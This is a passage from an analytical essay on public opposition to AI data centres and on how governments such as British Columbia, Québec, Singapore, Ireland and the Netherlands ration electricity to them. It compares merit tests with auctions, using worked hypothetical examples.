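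Garimella argues that this is not ordinary "not in my backyard" opposition, because about 70% of people object whether or not they live near a data centre. But that comparison does not settle the matter, since someone who lives far from any data centre can still object to having one in her own area and be happy for it to go elsewhere. The memo's question separates the two attitudes, and the responses differed by 18 points.

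If the problem is where the burdens fall, a larger national surplus will not solve it. Residents of the host town have a reason to agree only if the project itself benefits them. Yet the local benefits people find most convincing are the ones data centres provide least visibly. In the memo, good local jobs were the most popular reason for supporting a data centre, with 39% ranking them among their top three reasons.

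Garimella compares data centres with factories, which were also large and dirty but employed enough people to create a local faction that defended them. A data centre the size of a shopping mall may employ a few hundred people once construction ends, and in most towns nobody's livelihood depends on whether it wins local support.

### How usefulness can reduce support

A technology that does more work produces more surplus and threatens more jobs. Even where replacing staff adds to social surplus, the staff, their families and anyone who fears being next may oppose the industry because of it. Air conditioning never had this problem, because better air conditioners did not make their owners worry about losing income.

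In Annenberg's survey, respondents rated AI's likely effect in 13 areas. Only medical research had a positive net rating, with 57% expecting good effects and 16% bad ones. Employment and jobs had a net rating of minus 46 points. A new drug might therefore raise support for AI, while a better office assistant might lower it, even if both added the same amount to social surplus.

The evidence that job fears drive opposition to data centres is weaker. Few of the opponents Gallup surveyed gave AI itself as their reason. In Annenberg's survey, 70% of adults under 30 are opposed, the highest share of any age group, and they have the most to lose if AI takes entry-level jobs. But young people also tend to worry more about the environment, and Annenberg did not test which concern mattered more.

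### Proof that needs the buildings

Garimella describes the industry as stuck in a loop.

1. The public will accept data centres only after it sees life-changing benefits from AI.
2. Delivering those benefits requires much cheaper computing, and therefore many more data centres.
3. Building them quickly requires the public's acceptance.

If all three steps hold, they form a loop in which no company can begin. Nadella's argument would then be self-defeating as practical advice, because the industry could never earn the permission it needs.

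The first two steps are too strong. Companies can demonstrate some benefits without building more data centres, because the existing ones already give Americans an estimated $183 billion a year in consumer surplus. Garimella replies, in effect, that these benefits would not change people's minds. The median value of $11.48 a month supports him for the typical user, but not for the minority who value AI at more than $100.

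The third step fails if AI companies need acceptance only in some places. Bitcoin miners kept growing by moving to places that welcomed them, and voters in Harwood showed that such places still exist for data centres. AI companies could use the capacity they build there to produce benefits that might persuade other towns. But each refusal makes this slower and more expensive, and the remaining sites may lack power lines or water.

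Companies could seek support by offering something that does not depend on AI's future value. Unlike the promise of a cure for cancer, a binding contract to pay for grid upgrades gives residents a benefit, or at least removes a harm, on the day the project starts.

### Nadella's change of condition in June 2026

On 14 June 2026 Nadella published an essay, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". Climateer Invest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reprints a long extract. He argues that each company should build its own AI capability ("token capital") alongside the knowledge of its staff ("human capital"). He says a company should be able to replace one general AI model with another without losing what its own systems have learned.

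Nadella writes that the political economy would not tolerate a few models taking all the value, and that there is "no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire industries". He compares such a future with the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing emptied industrial regions although "the GDP numbers looked fine on the surface".

This changes premise 4. In early 2025 Nadella's benchmark was GDP growth of 10%. By the essay's reasoning, an economy could meet that benchmark and AI could still lose its permission because the gains had gone to too few people. He had already told Döpfner in 2025 that growth must spread broadly. The essay adds an example in which measured growth hid the harm. Social surplus, as economists define it, cannot express the condition that gains be widely shared, because it counts a dollar the same whoever receives it.

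Nadella repeated the case in a Wall Street Journal interview on 21 June, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*. In the interview, which *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella* reproduces, he called for society to share widely in AI's benefits and for companies to avoid depending on a few leading models. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build*, he also warned that AI companies could not keep promising mass job losses while demanding the power to build whatever they want.

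The new condition suits Microsoft. According to the Journal's article, the company lacked a competitive leading model of its own and had decided to help turn models into commodities. If customers can swap models freely, value moves from the firms that make them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to firms that sell the surrounding software and computing, such as Microsoft.

The more important weakness is that Nadella's remedy shares the gains among companies. An insurer that owned its AI systems would keep more of the value than one that rented everything from a model maker. But it could still dismiss half its staff, and Nadella writes that a company can hand over "a task, or even a job". The insurer's gains would not reach the town that hosts the data centre either. The condition is now closer to what voters seem to care about, but the people who voted on 3 November are not among the recipients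 he describes.

### Whether the opposition will fade

Some commentators expect the opposition to pass. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* blames it on misinformation and social panic, and points out that Loudoun County in Virginia has hosted a dense cluster of data centres for decades and is among the richest counties in the country. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports from a June poll that few people know much about the subject. Opinion that moved so far in ten months could move back, especially once an election campaign is over. In February, Bordelon and Miller's *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (2026) still described national opinion as up for grabs.

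The evidence so far gives little support to the view that people oppose data centres because they know little about them. The Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) reports that in a January survey, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Learning more may not have caused this hostility, since people who already dislike a project read more about it, but the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if ignorance explained the opposition. Loudoun's wealth does not show that data centres would be welcome elsewhere, because a county can be rich for many reasons.

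Another reply to the alarm is that opposition may matter less than it seems. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) argued in February that old power grids and slow connections to them were a far greater risk to the industry. Caltech (2026) later counted more than 50 counties that had banned data centres, nearly all temporarily, and at least 88 projects that companies had cancelled since 2021 amid political resistance.

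Those counts predate the November vote, which created longer-lasting obstacles. A temporary ban lapses unless officials renew it, but the Ohio towns wrote their limits into their charters. Even if opinion softens, residents will have to vote again before a company can build a large data centre there.

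## Governments that allocate electricity by economic benefit

Voters in an Ohio town can keep a large data centre out, but they cannot choose which data centres the country builds. Some governments do choose, by limiting the electricity available to new data centres and giving it to the projects they judge most beneficial. This is close to what Nadella says the public will demand, but these governments mostly count benefits to the place that supplies the power, and hardly any count what AI is worth to its users.

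### British Columbia's competition

BC Hydro, the electricity company owned by the Canadian province of British Columbia, normally has to serve any customer that meets its conditions. In November 2025 the province changed the law for a few industries. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework*, data centres that want 10 megawatts (MW) or more must now compete for a fixed supply. Over two years, 300 MW (enough for about 225,000 American homes) is available for AI and 100 MW for other data centres.

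The Government of British Columbia (2026) announced that industries such as AI must compete for electricity, while mining, forestry and gas companies do not have to. Its reason is that the competing industries want a lot of power quickly and bring limited benefits compared with electrifying older industries such as mining and gas.

BC Hydro's *2026 Call for Demand for Emerging Industries* (2026) divides the competition into two stages. In the first, an applicant must show that it is financially sound and offer to pay at least 10% more than the normal rate. It must also agree to cut its demand by at least 10% at a day's notice, without compensation, for at least 144 hours a year. In the second stage, BC Hydro scores each project out of 100 on five criteria and accepts the highest scorers until it has allocated all the available power.

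BC Hydro planned to tell applicants the outcome in mid-September 2026. It may publish the winners' names, but in its *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) it said it would keep individual bids private. Losing projects leave the queue, and selected projects are not guaranteed power because they still have to go through the usual connection process.

### One application from start to finish

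Suppose two hypothetical companies each want 100 MW. Cedar, a Canadian company, would use it to run AI for banks and government agencies from the site of a closed pulp mill. Summit, its American rival, would use it to run a popular chatbot.

BC Hydro's *2026 Call for Demand* (2026), a presentation for applicants, sets limits of 10 to 145 MW per site, and both are within them. Each provides a bank guarantee of C$2.5 million (C$25,000 per MW) and pays C$75,000 for a study of its connection. Each also agrees to cut its demand by 10 MW for 144 hours a year. This reduction of 1,440 MWh is less than 0.2% of what a 100 MW site uses in a year at full power.

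After the study, Cedar offers to pay 15% more than the normal rate and Summit offers 40% more. The maximum scores below are BC Hydro's, but the two companies' scores are invented, because BC Hydro has not published a formula for turning an application into points.

| Criterion | Maximum | Cedar | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits to BC Hydro, including the price offered and willingness to cut demand | 30 | 18 | 27 |
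| Data sovereignty, including where the company is registered and how much control foreigners have | 30 | 27 | 6 |
| Benefits to the community and province, including jobs, training and reuse of industrial land | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Benefits to First Nations (Indigenous peoples), including jobs, contracts and a share of ownership | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Environment, including reuse of heat and efficient use of power and water | 10 | 7 | 7 |
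| Total | 100 | 76 | 58 |

Cedar wins by 18 points. Summit could not close the gap by paying more, because a perfect score on the first criterion would add only 3 points. If the normal price is $60 per MWh and each company uses 800,000 MWh a year, Summit's premium would bring in $19.2 million a year and Cedar's $7.2 million. The province therefore gives up $12 million a year, mostly for domestic control.

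Cedar could still lose, because BC Hydro will not shrink a project to fit the remaining supply. If two 120 MW projects scored above 76, only 60 MW would be left, and Cedar would have to wait for the next competition, which BC Hydro expects in early 2028.

None of the five criteria covers what the services are worth to their users. If Summit's users gained $200 million a year and Cedar's gained $50 million, the scores would be the same.

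### Québec and Singapore

In Québec, an electricity distributor needs the economy and energy minister's authorisation to supply any customer that asks for 5 MW or more (Government of Quebec, 2025). For cryptocurrency mining, the threshold is only 50 kW. The rule covers both factories and data centres, so they can compete for the same power, which they cannot do in British Columbia.

Officials compare the projects with one another. A description of the method in a 2024 filing with the provincial energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie (2024), gives the aim as the greatest economic, social and environmental return from the available megawatts. CNW's *Raccordement d'une puissance de 5 MW et plus*, a government press release, lists the criteria:

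- the technical feasibility of the connection and its effect on the grid
- the benefits to the economy and to regional development
- the environmental and social impact
- consistency with government policy

The release gives no weights, and the last criterion is broad enough to justify almost any decision.

In the first round, the minister accepted 11 of 21 projects, or 956 of the 2,671 MW requested, according to CNW's *Une première sélection de projets industriels de plus de 5 MW* (2023). Another release reports that the government had refused 24 projects totaling 1,345 MW.

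A newer cabinet memo by the Government of Quebec (2026) describes two problems with the rule. Reviewing every large request has delayed clearly useful projects in health care, housing and electric public transport. And when a customer changes what it uses its electricity for, the minister can no longer ensure that the province makes the best use of it. Data centres make the second problem worse, since they can switch the same computers from screening for cancer to generating advertisements.

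The law firm BLG (2026) reports that a recent energy law, Bill 69, updates the criteria for large customers, emphasising responsible use and strategic priorities.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since released capacity in batches. Its economic development and digital industry agencies choose which operators receive it. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) announced an offer of at least 200 MW in December 2025. The Board's *Four data centre proposals selected* reports that the agencies have since provisionally allocated 200 MW to four operators. Because the size of each batch limits developers, an operator can meet every requirement and still receive no capacity.

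Singapore's second call for data centre applications had strategic, economic and environmental criteria, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*. The government's first stated aim was to strengthen Singapore's position as a trusted international hub for AI and data centre investment. The environmental requirements are more exact, and at least half of a data centre's power must come from approved green sources, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*. For every 100 kWh that the computers use, the building may use at most 25 kWh more for cooling and everything else.

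### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland has more reason than most countries to ration power. Data centres' share of its electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, according to the energy regulator's *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (CRU, 2025). In 2021 the regulator told the grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. It denied that this was a moratorium, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* argues that the criteria were strict enough to have the same effect.

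The regulator replaced those criteria in December 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the main requirements for data centres above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW). Each must provide new generation, on site or nearby, that can run on demand, and bring about enough new renewable generation to match at least 80% of its annual use. The grid operators, EirGrid and ESB Networks, apply these rules and consider whether the local grid is short of capacity.

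The 80% requirement is demanding. A 100 MW data centre running at full power uses 0.88 TWh a year, so it would have to add 0.70 TWh of renewable electricity a year. That would take about 270 MW of new wind farms if they produce 30% of their maximum output over a year.

These conditions require a data centre to offset the burden it puts on the grid, but they don't cover jobs or the value of its services. A separate government statement from 2022 includes economic benefit in its six principles for data centres. The government prefers projects that bring strong economic activity and employment, and it also wants them to benefit communities and small businesses. An applicant that met these principles would still need the generation that the grid conditions require.

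Much of the Dutch grid is full, and companies wait years for a connection. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, the Dutch regulator, ACM, lets grid operators move some applicants ahead of others based on their usefulness, not their contribution to economic growth. Projects that relieve the shortage, such as some batteries, go first. Emergency services, defence and urgent medical care come next, followed by basic needs such as drinking water, housing and schools. Everyone else waits in order of application.

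The Dutch rules give no priority to an exporter with a thousand employees or to an ordinary data centre. Priority depends on the customer applying for the connection, not on the people it serves, so a hospital could get priority for its own building, but the data centre that runs the hospital's AI could not.

More governments are adopting such tests. *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the Canadian province will apply its test to both new projects and those already under review.

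### What the tests count

The criteria these governments use only partly match social surplus. British Columbia's list includes jobs and ownership, and other governments also cite tax, investment, exports and research.

| What a government may count | How it affects social surplus |
|---|---|
| Jobs | A cost, unless the workers would otherwise be idle |
| Tax, or a premium on the electricity price | A transfer from the company to the public |
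| Investment | A cost until somebody uses the building |
| Exports | Count the same as sales at home |
| Research | A gain, especially if others can use the results |
| Local ownership | Changes who gets the profit, but not the total |
| Cutting demand when power is short | A gain, because the utility needs less equipment |
| Cleaner power | A gain, because it reduces external costs |
| What users gain beyond what they pay | A gain that none of the published criteria mention |

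A project can therefore score well by being wasteful, for example by hiring people it does not need. The criteria about the grid and pollution follow social surplus most closely.

The largest omission is the gain to users, which the Stanford survey estimated at $183 billion a year for Americans alone. A provincial government has some reason to leave it out, because most of a chatbot's users live elsewhere and the chatbot can run elsewhere too. If British Columbia turned Summit away and the company built in Alberta, its users would hardly notice. British Columbia's decision affects their gain only through differences between the two sites, such as cost or opening date.

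But other governments can reason in the same way, and if they all do, none of them counts the benefits to users. When computing power is scarce everywhere, refusing electricity to a data centre in one place reduces the total supply, and users face higher prices or worse service. National governments could at least count the benefits to their own hospitals and schools, which Nadella emphasised at Davos and which officials can easily observe. British Columbia comes closest to this by giving points for the share of a data centre set aside for "digital sovereignty", but those points reward control over data rather than better treatment or teaching.

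Winners may also fail to deliver the benefits they promised. BC Hydro's bank guarantee does not depend on whether the promised jobs appear. BC Hydro returns the guarantee soon after the power starts flowing, but keeps it if the winner withdraws or has not started using power by the end of 2034.

### Selling the power instead

Economists who dislike these tests generally prefer to allocate electricity by price, most directly through an auction. Suppose a utility has 300 MW to offer and four companies each state the most they would pay above the normal rate.

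| Company | Power wanted | Highest premium per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 MW | $45 |
| B | 100 MW | $30 |
| C | 80 MW | $20 |
| D | 100 MW | $12 |

A, B and C get the power, and each pays D's losing bid of $12. A company's own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has little reason to bid less than the power is worth to it, and the utility does not have to judge anyone's plans.

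If the winners ran at full power, the premium would raise about $31.5 million a year. BC Hydro serves about four million people, so an equal split would give each of them less than $8 a year. If the money went only to three host towns of 10,000 people each, every resident would get about $1,050 a year. Paying the host towns would compensate the people who bear most of the burden, which a merit test does only if it requires such payments.

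Auctions also leave out most of what users gain. A company bids according to what it expects to earn, so a free chatbot that people value highly may lose to a less useful paid service. Public hospitals and universities would have the same difficulty. A government could reserve some power for essential services, as the Dutch rules do, and auction the rest.

Two other prices, a full-cost tariff for large customers and a pollution tax, would serve different purposes. In February 2026 Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, asked its regulator for a full-cost tariff (*A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, 2026). If the regulator agrees, a data centre in Québec will need the minister's approval and will also have to pay the higher rate. Muller estimates that a pollution tax in Iowa would be about 15 cents per kWh.

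The tax would be far lower in British Columbia and Québec, where dams produce most of the electricity, so it would steer data centres towards two of the places that now ration them. A 100 MW data centre running at 55% of capacity would cause about $73 million of damage a year in Iowa. If British Columbia refused such a data centre and it went to Iowa instead, the refusal could do more harm than good. This comparison slightly overstates the harm of refusing, because hydroelectric power that British Columbia does not use can replace gas-fired power in neighbouring markets.

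### Foresight, lobbying and moving abroad

The main objection to merit tests is that officials cannot know which uses of AI will matter. BC Hydro is now judging applications for projects that may not use any power until 2034. Officials can make the same mistake in other industries. In 2023 Québec set aside electricity for a battery factory planned by the Swedish company Northvolt, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and the province gave up on the project later that year. Bidders in an auction can be just as wrong, but they lose their own money, so those who expect to fail have a reason not to bid.

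Critics also worry that companies will compete to please officials. In the Conservative Caucus of B.C.'s *NDP rations electricity for new industries while letting B.C.'s core industries decline*, opposition critic David Williams objected that the process "risks picking winners and losers" and avoids the real problem, a shortage of affordable power. To limit lobbying, BC Hydro bars applicants from contacting members of the provincial government to influence the result, and has an independent lawyer observe the process.

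These safeguards came after the government had written the rules. While drafting them, officials met 33 industry representatives, along with First Nations and local governments. In response to their feedback, the government reduced the premium that successful projects must pay and the amount by which they must cut demand. Some of the feedback may have been good advice. But lobbying over the criteria can be worth more than lobbying over one application, and the exemption for gas and mining is worth more than either. The rules also let BC Hydro use its discretion "with no requirement to act reasonably or provide reasons", so a losing applicant would find it hard to show that it was treated unfairly.

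Rationing can also push projects abroad. After Singapore's pause, many developers built just across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, where the grid relies much more on coal. Singapore kept its electricity and land for other uses, but some of the pollution moved to its neighbour. China's ban on Bitcoin mining also moved projects and some of their pollution abroad.

Defenders of merit tests reply that the usual alternative is a queue. The public paid for the grid, and when capacity runs short, someone has to go without. A queue favours speculators and gives electricity to whoever applied first, regardless of the value of its use, as the ammunition maker Nammo found. British Columbia's energy minister, Adrian Dix, also defended the province's competition as a response to rising electricity rates in American states with many data centres, according to Global News.

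This is a good argument for merit tests over a first-come, first-served queue, but a weaker one for merit tests over an auction, which would also end the advantage of applying first and would raise more money for the public. Merit tests are most convincing when officials can check the answer, such as whether a data centre brings its own generation or will switch off when the grid is short of power, and least convincing when officials have to rank one company's AI services above another's.

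An official process does not settle whether the public agrees, either. During British Columbia's election campaign in October 2026, eight months after the competition opened, the Green leader, Emily Lowan, said the governing party's policies on AI data centres did not go far enough. The Canadian Press' *BC Greens say public must have a say whether AI data centres get built* (2026) reports that she wanted the public to help decide which go ahead. Her party had already promised to block new data centres until the province regulated them more strictly.
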